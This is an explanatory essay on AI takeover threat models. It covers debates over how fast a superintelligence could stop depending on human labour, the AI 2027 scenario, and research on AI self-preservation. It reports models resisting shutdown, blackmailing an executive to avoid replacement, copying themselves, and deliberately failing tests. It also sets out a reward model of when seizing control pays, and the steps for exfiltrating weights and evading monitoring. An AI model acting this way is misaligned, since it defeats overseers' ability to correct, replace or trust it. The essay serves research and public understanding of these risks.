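The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a timescale based on the history of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They expect it to have enormous effects but reject the habit of treating it as something like a separate species.

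Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He divides the process into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally whole organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. The last stage takes decades, and he thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

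His model is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. At first, owners only replaced this engine with an electric one, and gained little. The benefits came when they realised they could send power anywhere, and so could lay out the building around an assembly line. That took 40 years, because it also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws.

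Narayanan accepts that AI companies could achieve recursive self-improvement, but denies that it would automatically produce superintelligence. He argues that many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment needs clinical trials that may involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing removes that wait. Reversing Lee's time machine example, he says a visitor from the ancient past would think us superintelligent because we have better tools and have learned more, even though our brains are no better.

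Narayanan writes about how quickly people will adopt AI, but an AI building for its own purposes would face different obstacles. It could design its factories around the new technology from the first day, without retraining workers or waiting for labour laws to change. His history is more useful for predicting how much automation would already exist when a superintelligence appeared. If companies take decades to automate their mines and factories, a superintelligence that appears early will have very few machines to take over.

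Narayanan also says his forecast holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and many people in AI expect one. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes their view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Even at ten times the normal rate, work that would take people thirty years would still take three.

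### Today's robots and human-speed projects

Lee's 2023 essay relied heavily on the state of robotics at the time, when robots were few and mostly built for one job in one factory. A superintelligence that appeared tomorrow could do little with such robots, but one that appeared in fifteen years might find much better ones. Lee recognises this, so he wants people to think carefully before deploying those better robots. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that generally capable robots are not far off, and a separate RAND paper examines the security risks of combining human-level AI with highly mobile, dexterous machines.

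The main disagreement in the debate between Cotra and Lee was whether humanoid robots are limited more by their hardware or their software. Cotra leans towards software. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and if Cotra is right, a superintelligence could put them to much better use as soon as it controlled them. Lee thinks the problem is the hands and motors, in which case better software would help less. But he concedes that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, say, bigger knobs. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

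The other weakness is that all these examples come from projects run at human speed and under human constraints. Lee does not know exactly why Starship did not grow faster, but he suspects a combination of engineering, maintenance and thin profit margins. Waymo has to build its fleet, but it also has to wait for regulators. An AI making robots for its own use would not care about profit margins, and might ignore regulators if it no longer feared them, but it would still have to build the factories and maintain the robots. Lee's decades include commercial and regulatory delays as well as physical ones, and he does not estimate how long the physical delays alone would last. In the Manhattan Project, a wartime government that worried little about profit or permission built a new industry and a working bomb within six years of Szilard's letter.

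## The case that it would use human labour until machines replaced it

Writers who take the middle position expect a superintelligence to get its physical work done much as the Manhattan Project did. The project paid tens of thousands of workers, most of whom did not know they were building a bomb. A superintelligence would not need to build robots in secret or become independent quickly, because companies and governments would pay people to build what it needed, and would later pay for the machines that replaced them. These writers agree with Lee that the physical work would take a long time, but they deny that people would stay in control during it.

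### Why companies would do the building

Cotra expects the race to automate to be fast. She doubts that regulation, workplace habits or physical bottlenecks would delay AI companies and chipmakers by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could buy it or build a replacement. Earlier AI systems would already run much of the supply chain by then, so installing a better one would be quick. Her argument is more convincing for chip designers than for mines and electricity grids, where owners need permits and equipment lasts for decades.

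Even in chipmaking, people disagree about how profitable it would be to replace workers with machines. In Cotra and Lee's *Asterisk* debate, Lee doubted that a chip factory without workers would run dramatically faster, and assumed that factory owners had already automated most of the routine tasks. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee agreed that extra factories would be profitable, but suspected that the obstacle to building them is the need for Taiwanese engineers' unwritten expertise, which a robot arm does not replace.

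Holden Karnofsky describes how the profit motive could also multiply the AI systems themselves. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. In his example on Cold Takes, training takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and each copy could do any job that a person can do from a computer.

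Karnofsky expects that if these systems had hostile aims, they would still mostly do their jobs, because good behaviour leads people to make more of them and put them in charge of more companies, vehicles and weapons. He compares them to a discontented population that avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government and waits for a real chance of winning. Although the copies could not mend a power line themselves, they could supply all the managers and engineers for a human workforce that did.

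If the AI waited, people would also come to depend on it. Yampolskiy imagines it becoming part of telecommunications, energy grids, banking, healthcare and supply chains over decades, until people could hardly manage without it. They could still cut its power, but doing so would also disrupt their hospitals and payments. The AI would need as many workers as before, but they would have a strong reason not to stop it.

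### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed account of this path is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025. It has two endings, and in the one where the United States and China keep racing, an AI takes over. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, regardless of what people want. It does not try to leave its data centre, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model as long as it seems trustworthy. It designs that model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.

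By December 2027 Agent-5 is superintelligent and advises most senior American government officials. It could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps to ordinary politics. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's leading AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries set up special economic zones, where an AI plans the work and officials waive the usual rules. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere move in for very high pay. Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct every detail of their work building factories, which by the end of the year make a million robots a month.

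The two countries then agree to replace their rival AIs with a jointly designed successor, but it serves the goals of the two AIs rather than those of the countries. It waits until mid-2030, when robots can do everything it needs, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the AI attacks only after it has "automated enough of the economy to survive without us".

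In AI 2027, about two and a half years pass between the arrival of superintelligence and the end of its need for people. For nearly all of that time it has more real power than any government, and it never has to escape, because OpenBrain and the government give it everything it asks for. The scenario's plot summary says that getting itself deployed widely is easy for the AI, since it is "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

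In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said that a superintelligence would at first have millions of people on its payroll. It could hire people who knew nothing about construction, watch through their phone cameras and tell them where each part went. It would also buy or rent car factories and convert them to make robots, as governments converted factories during the Second World War. He expects robot production to be more of a bottleneck than teaching the robots what to do.

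AI 2027 does not present its dates as a firm forecast. By the time of that interview, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could match people in all areas had slipped to 2029. In 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, reported that AI coding had since advanced faster than it expected. That supports the first half of the story, in which software improves software, but it is much weaker evidence for the second half, in which new factories produce a million robots a month within a year of the first superintelligence.

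### Paying, deceiving and coercing people

Lee's 2023 essay in Understanding AI contains the main objection to any plan that relies on human helpers. He accepts that an AI might trick gullible people into sending it money or revealing secrets, but argues that it would need co-conspirators who would work on a project for months or years and hide it from their friends and families. People trust old friends more than strangers, and find a conversation in person more persuasive than a phone call or an email. An AI has no old friends and can't meet anyone in person, so Lee finds it hard to imagine many people being that loyal to one.

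Lee's objection still counts heavily against an escaped AI that needs a large hidden workforce. Some people have since become more attached to AI systems than the objection would suggest, as the demands to bring back GPT-4o showed, but wanting a chatbot restored takes far less commitment than keeping a criminal secret for years. The objection is much weaker against the scenario in AI 2027, where the builders work openly for a company that their government supports. Most of them don't know what the factories are for and would be horrified to find out.

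That plot doesn't require extraordinary persuasiveness either. The authors are unsure whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, so they left that ability out. Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives excellent advice, and they think the plot would still work if it were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Its case is also easy to make, because the officials it advises already want to believe that it is safe and that they are beating China.

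AI systems have already begun to hire people for small jobs. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 by the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, lets AI agents pay people to do things in the physical world. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Other advertisements offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions an AI-managed laundromat, one of several trials meant to show how agents hire workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong.

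More than 518,000 people had signed up by the middle of that month, according to WIRED figures cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, but the site had only about 11,000 advertisements, or one for every 47 people. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes looking for work there for two days and earning nothing. So plenty of people are willing to take orders from software if it pays. But these errands take an hour or two, and nobody has yet shown an AI agent running a large workforce through a long and complicated project.

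An AI could also use force. Karnofsky suggests that it might blackmail or threaten political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AI systems. It might also have human allies buy property where it could keep servers and factories. The site would look to the authorities like any other private business. If it gathered enough weapons and supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

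An AI could hold this kind of power while still depending on human labour. Every human government has depended on the labour of the people it ruled, and some have ruled by terror for decades. But those governments had police and soldiers to enforce their orders in person. Until it had robots that could do this, an AI would need people to enforce its orders, and those people would have to keep obeying it after they understood what they were working for.

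### How many people it would need

Cotra guesses that an AI population today would need tens of millions of people. She expects this number to matter to policymakers before full self-sufficiency does. In the debate she proposed a weaker milestone, an AI population that needs only a thousand people. They would do unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do.

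Lee agreed that AI could direct a whole society in this way, perhaps a decade or more before robots could affordably replace the workers. He hoped that people would refuse to put up with it. He also thought the AI would need tens of millions of workers. If a thousand were enough, he said, it could replace them with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing the robots.

Cotra said she was imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing whatever was left over, as in today's most automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee still said no, because somebody has to fell trees, climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and crawl under buildings to connect it. These jobs are scattered across the world, so one small group in one place could not do them all. He did not know whether the work would take millions of people or hundreds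 of millions.

The novelist Charles Stross estimated in 2010 that maintaining the present level of technology takes between 100 million and a billion people, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). The top of the range is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial parts of China. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* gives part of his reasoning. Civil aviation alone may need half a million people across its specialities. A niche that employs only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year to replace those who leave, and it needs people to teach them.

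Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* gives a later estimate that falls inside that range. It starts with an American population of 400 million, then adds 100 million people abroad who make the goods America imports and another 100 million who supply those people. The total of 600 million would be enough, and a smaller number might be too.

Stross's lower limit is several times Cotra's guess, but he counted a whole society, including children, teachers and holiday flights, while Cotra counted only the people whose work keeps AI running. An AI population would not need holiday flights, and it could replace Stross's 500 experts with copies of one system that had learned their speciality. It would save the least labour on the scattered manual work that Lee describes. Its human workers would also need food, houses and doctors, so an AI that employed ten million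 people directly would have to keep many more alive.

A workforce of a few thousand would be easier to bribe or threaten, but each worker would be harder to replace. A few hundred people who refused to work could stop every mine or power station where machines could do every job but theirs. Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure how replaceable the last workers are, and the AI might not be sure either. It could find out by keeping them away from a site for a while, but that could expose the AI.

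### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks that AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and that it might be within five. She writes that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AI systems left behind could probably keep going for centuries. Lee puts the chance of AI becoming self-sufficient within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

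These forecasts start from 2026, so they include the time it takes to develop a superintelligence. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that she expects AI to be able to carry on AI research by itself, however badly, within a couple of years. About two years later she expects *parity*, when losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing all the people. Within another year she expects *supremacy*, when research would go faster without people. She thinks independence in producing chips and power would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

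That schedule puts supremacy in research at about 2031, which leaves roughly five years for the physical work if AI is to be self-sufficient by 2036. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but his median forecast is that the physical work would then take another forty. The two disagree much more about how long the physical work would take than about how soon AI will be clever enough.

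Much of the gap comes from tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on those tasks, because automating them is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will be better at working out an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments.

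An AI that kept people at work would have a third answer to Lee's thought experiment, because the engineers would still be there. It could watch them through the cameras it used to direct them, ask them questions, and let its robots practise beside them until the robots stopped making mistakes. The thought experiment is therefore a strong argument against killing everyone early, but a much weaker argument that an AI willing to wait could not replace them. Lee's forecast is also long because robots' hands are not good enough, and watching people would not fix that.

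### Whether it could afford to wait

Waiting gives an AI more robots and more trust, but it also gives people more time to discover what it is planning. In AI 2027, an older model notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Other tests suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because the majority are more afraid of falling behind China, and the AI's waiting pays off. In the other ending, the committee decides to slow down, and humans remain in control.

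Discovery is only one of the dangers of waiting. *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that training might change a model's goals, which the model would consider as bad as defeat. Its developer might also drop it for a better model or because the company's plans had changed. Yampolskiy's patient AI has no natural lifespan, but AI companies have so far retired their models within a few years. A model in this position would have to weigh how fast its chances were improving against how fast its goals were drifting. The essay concludes that the first takeover attempt might come from a fairly weak system that would risk too much by waiting.

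A model that expected to be replaced could try to pass its goals on to its successor, as Agent-4 does. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that even a model that helped to train its successor might not know how to shape the successor's goals, might get no opportunity to do so, or might be unable to use an opportunity while people were monitoring its work.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward for each period in which it keeps running, and values each period at 99% of the one before. As long as people control it, there is a 1% chance in each period that they will shut it down. If it cooperates for ever, it can expect 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 units. If it seizes control at once, it can expect 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99 units, minus whatever it loses in the fight. So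 it should seize control immediately unless it would lose more than about 49 units in the fight.

However, Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI gains no strength by waiting. Both assumptions favour acting now, and relaxing them can make waiting the better choice. Suppose the AI loses nothing by fighting, gains nothing from a failed attempt, and has a 60% chance of success today. Acting now is then worth about 59 units. If ten more periods would raise its chance to 95%, waiting is worth about 86. But if the risk of shutdown were 10% in each period, waiting would be worth only about 36, and the AI should act at once.

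Whether the AI should wait therefore depends largely on how likely people are to catch or replace it in the meantime. Close monitoring and frequent retraining make waiting more dangerous for it, and could provoke it to act early, when people would have a better chance of defeating it. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* adds that, besides hiding or fighting, an AI too weak to win could say openly what it wants and offer something in exchange, or ask for legal rights.

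The risk to the AI also falls as it gains power. Agent-4 is in most danger while people can still read its test results and vote on its future. Its successors write their own test results, and by 2029 they have merged with the only rival that understood what they were doing. After that, they lose very little by waiting, and the number of robots grows every month.

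## Would an advanced AI system try to survive?

The three positions differ on how quickly a superintelligence could do without people, but all assume that it would want to keep running. It could come to want this in three ways, and each would lead it to behave differently.

Survival could be an instrumental goal, meaning a means to some other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any system with a goal would have reason to become more efficient, protect the goal from change, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives the example of a chess program whose only purpose is to win. Even this program has a reason to stay on until the game ends. For such a system, "learning that it wants to survive" means working out that its task will fail if it stops. But the program has no reason to care what happens after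 the game, and little reason to protect itself if another program could finish the game equally well. A system with this motive would need its own mines and chip factories only if its goal took many years to achieve, or never ended.

An AI system might also try to survive out of habit. Language models learn from human writing, which includes accounts of people and fictional machines fighting to stay alive, and later training rewards the models for getting past obstacles. A model could therefore try to survive without having worked out that survival serves any purpose. It would be falling into a familiar role, and a different prompt or more training might change the behaviour.

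The system could also value survival for its own sake, as a final goal. Training might produce this goal by accident, much as evolution left people with a fear of death. The system might first notice this preference when somebody threatened to switch it off. It would protect itself even after finishing its task, or if a replacement would do the work better.

### Is intelligence enough?

An AI system could try to survive without any instinct to do so, if it is intelligent enough to notice that it has to be running to achieve its goal. This instrumental argument is a reply to sceptics who say that even a very intelligent system would be indifferent to its own end. They can argue that people fear death because natural selection favoured ancestors who avoided it, and that AI systems have no such ancestry. Bostrom combines the instrumental argument with the claim that a system of any intelligence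 could have almost any final goal.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a stronger objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He points out that an AI may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. It might accept shutdown for the sake of that goal, even if surviving would help with most of the others. An AI that is unsure what people want should also take an order to shut down as evidence that carrying on might do harm, and may therefore prefer to stop. This second argument applies only if the AI is unsure. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that an AI certain of its objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, unless the person controlling the switch is perfectly rational.

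Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a mathematical reason to expect an AI to resist shutdown in unfamiliar situations. Training scores an AI only on the situations it meets, so many different reward functions, or rules for valuing outcomes, fit the same training equally well. One of these rules might give shutdown the highest value in some new situation. Swapping that value with the value of a state the AI could keep returning to creates another rule that fits the training just as well. Under the new rule, the AI does better by staying on, provided it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. If there are nine such states, nine rules favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce any of these rules, the AI will accept shutdown about one time in ten.

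Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. Similarly, an AI that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour them in a new situation. This is a good objection to the arithmetic, but it assumes that training taught the right lesson, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

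An intelligent system does not have to want to survive, and could even want to be shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building systems with shutdown as their final goal. Critics warn that such a system might manipulate people into switching it off, a problem that Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious.

### Orders to stop

Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, ran the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. It gave models math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Some models interfered with the script and kept working. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs when the researchers gave it no instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 runs when they told it to "allow yourself to be shut down".

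The later published study covered 13 models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs.

Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied to Palisade that ambiguous instructions explained much of the effect. When they explicitly told three leading models to keep asking for problems and let the shutdown script run, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. A system that valued its own survival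 above its instructions should have resisted more when told this. However, Palisade found that models that already resisted did so somewhat more often when warned that they would never run again.

The DeepMind result is strong evidence that those models don't have a powerful survival drive. It is weaker evidence against the instrumental argument, because a model can recognise that shutdown would stop its work and still give more weight to a clear order.

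Newer models usually obey shutdown requests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into recordings of programming work and let models check whether each request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of the time on the three sets of tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any set, 11.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

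When models gave a reason for carrying on, it was usually that the request looked suspicious or that the work should come first. Doubt about the request can't explain every case, because on recordings of real developers' work, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

When Fable 5 had no way to check whether requests to stop were genuine, the rate at which it disobeyed them in one set of tests rose from 0% to 23%. That may reflect caution more than self-preservation. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always obeyed genuine requests, but it also obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had planted in its files.

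### Threats of replacement

In Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, also from 2025, researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm, each with an ordinary business task. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

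Some of the models' written reasoning sounds as if they wanted to survive. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, quotes GPT-4.5 citing an "explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence" before it drafted its threat. The commentary argues that a court would treat such words from a person as evidence of intent. But a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. The researchers had also deliberately removed the less harmful options, and they had seen nothing similar in ordinary use.

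Anthropic's later research favours habit as the explanation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that most of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, which left it poorly prepared to act as an agent. In the blackmail test, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It had probably learned what to expect from science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the prompt gave it a different name.

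The researchers then trained a model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Stories should have had less effect on a model that had only calculated that blackmail would help it finish its task. Recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test, but this is weaker evidence of good character than it seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a similar score partly because it was trained on scenarios like those in the test, and it still misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did.

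Other researchers have tested whether models copy themselves when under threat. When Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it would be replaced, it tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model variants from 2024 and 2025 on a cluster of computers where an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service. Eighteen launched new copies in at least some runs. Only seven completed the task in any run, by setting up a separate service that the process did not threaten. The most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70% of runs.

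These results show far more about ability than motive. Liu and colleagues had told the agents that their "primary mission" was to keep the service available, so an agent that made copies was following instructions. The copies also stayed on the same cluster.

### Protecting itself or protecting its work

To separate self-interest from diligence, researchers need to change what happens to the model while keeping the rest of the situation the same. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed each of 23 models the test scores of a working AI system and a slightly better replacement. They asked the model to decide whether to upgrade, once as the current system and once as the replacement. They counted it as bias if the model opposed the upgrade in the first role but supported it in the second.

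Most models did this in more than 40% of cases, with rates ranging from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. When the gap in scores was small, a biased model would invent costs of switching when it was the current system and dismiss them when it was the replacement. However, a replacement that is not yet running has no operation to preserve, so some of what the test measures may be a tendency to argue for whichever side the prompt assigns.

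In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recent models in a more realistic setting. A simulated person discusses a problem with an agent, the agent finds out that solving it would mean its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and the person leaves the decision to the agent. Agents acted to prevent or delay that outcome in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 35% of the cases that counted as self-preservation, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did. Some of these cases may reflect incompetence rather than self-preservation, since agents sometimes ended the conversation too early.

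The agents mentioned their own fate in 37% of the cases and the task in 30%. Such reasons prove little by themselves, but the two groups of cases responded differently when the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode. Cases where agents mentioned their own fate fell from 10% of all runs to 3%, while cases where they mentioned the task stayed at 12%. Agents also deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when it would not.

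Other comparisons suggest that agents may be protecting their work or the people who depend on it. When the researchers asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of runs. It resisted in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In a cost-cutting scenario, agents defended an ordinary software tool at least as often as they defended themselves. They sometimes protect other AI systems too. University of California researchers who found this suggested that models may be copying human concern for others (Fortune, 2026).

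Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in Zhang and colleagues' study but refused genuine shutdown requests in at most 1.1% of Biyani and colleagues' tests. The results probably differ because Biyani and colleagues gave a direct order, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the agent decide, and nobody objected if it delayed. A superintelligence with wide responsibilities would often have the same freedom.

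### From today's models to a superintelligence

Some worrying behaviour has occurred outside tests of self-preservation. Researchers at Alibaba reported that ROME, an experimental agent, mined cryptocurrency during its training without being asked. This fits Omohundro's list, since money and computing power are useful for most goals, but it does not show that the agent was trying to stay alive. Hundreds of OpenAI's test agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but they were trying to pass a test rather than to survive, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

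Earlier that year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It counted any reason an agent might attempt harmful actions as a motive, so a wish to survive is only one possibility.

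Self-preservation does not clearly get stronger as models improve. In Palisade's tests, the most capable models resisted shutdown most. But Migliarini and colleagues found no consistent link between self-preservation bias and scores on a hard science test, and letting one Qwen model reason at length cut its bias from 77% to 33%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, while its smaller relative Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%. These differences suggest that training matters more than intelligence. If so, developers may be able to limit self-preservation by training their models well, but a superintelligence built by a developer who does not could still try to preserve itself.

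It is also hard to know how a model would behave if it believed the threat was real. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it described the scenario as real and 6.5% of the runs where it called it a test. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in newer models, whose rate fell from 68% to 60% when they were told it was an evaluation. A superintelligence that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to pass such tests and would be better at recognising them, so a good score would be weak evidence that it was safe.

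Almost all of these experiments also give a model a task in its prompt and watch it for a short time. Biyani and colleagues note that their results cover only goals supplied this way, and a model that acquired its own goals in training might resist more. None of the experiments shows a model planning over years to keep itself running, which becoming independent of human infrastructure would require.

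An AI system has a stronger instrumental reason to survive when its task is longer. A model fixing a program for an hour loses very little if somebody stops it, especially if another copy can take over. A superintelligence that had agreed to run a company for twenty years would need itself, or a successor it trusted, to still be running in the twentieth year. It would therefore have a reason to care about power and spare parts even if training had not given it a wish to survive for its own sake.

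## Could it copy itself out and find computers to run on?

To escape, an AI system would have to obtain its weights, send them elsewhere, find AI chips that could run them, pay for those chips or take them over, and keep the new copy running. A superintelligence would presumably beat any human hacker at the steps that need only software, but the size of its weights file and the limited number of chips in the world would still constrain it.

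A model normally has no access to its own weights. They are stored on servers that the developer guards, and the model only reads prompts and writes replies or commands. To copy the weights, it would have to break into those servers undetected. If the developer published the weights for anyone to download, a superintelligence would not need to escape, because other people would already be running copies of it.

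### Moving the file

Suppose a model has one trillion *parameters*, the numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would send it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer limited unexplained outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take more than nine days.

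To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the chips' own memory. A common AI chip has 80 gigabytes, so this model needs at least thirteen of them, and in practice more, because the chips also need memory for the text they are working on. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some of the most capable models may have more than five trillion parameters.

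| Parameters | File size at one byte each | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 gigabytes | Under 4 minutes | 1 |
| 122 billion | 122 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| 5 trillion | 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 63 |

Even the largest of these files could be copied out overnight, and a single 72-chip cabinet could hold the model. But these are the minimums for running one copy. In the Sable story, the AI uses 200,000 chips for its first night of thinking. An escaped copy on thirteen chips would have the original's knowledge and skills but could do only a tiny fraction of the thinking.

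The transfer might also reveal the escape. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. However, AI companies move large model files all the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, cites a median of ten days for a company to notice an intruder, long enough for even the slowed transfer to finish. A developer that watched its weights closely should notice much sooner.

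A system could make the file smaller by training a much smaller model to imitate it, a process called distillation. A copy with 27 billion parameters would run on one chip and take only minutes to send. But small models know less and make more mistakes on long tasks, and nobody knows how small a model could be and still be superintelligent. Training the small model would also use the developer's chips, and somebody might notice. The small model might not share the original's goals either, in which case releasing it would not preserve the original.

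### Testing the steps separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured many of the abilities that escape would require. Its *RepliBench* is a set of 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, getting copies to run on new machines, obtaining money and computing power, and keeping hold of the new machines. In one task, the model has to open a cloud computing account. In another, it has to fake a photograph and an identity card well enough to pass a simple identity check like those financial companies use. AISI ran all the tasks in a sealed environment and simulated payment firms and cloud companies where it could.

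Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models in the original tests, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is generous, because a model that succeeded on only 7% of its attempts would score 52%, and an agent trying to steal its weights from a real company might not get a second attempt.

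The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check. They also struggled to get past realistic protection around the weights and to set up copies that would keep running. Some scores may understate what the models could do, because they sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or said they had finished a task when they had done nothing.

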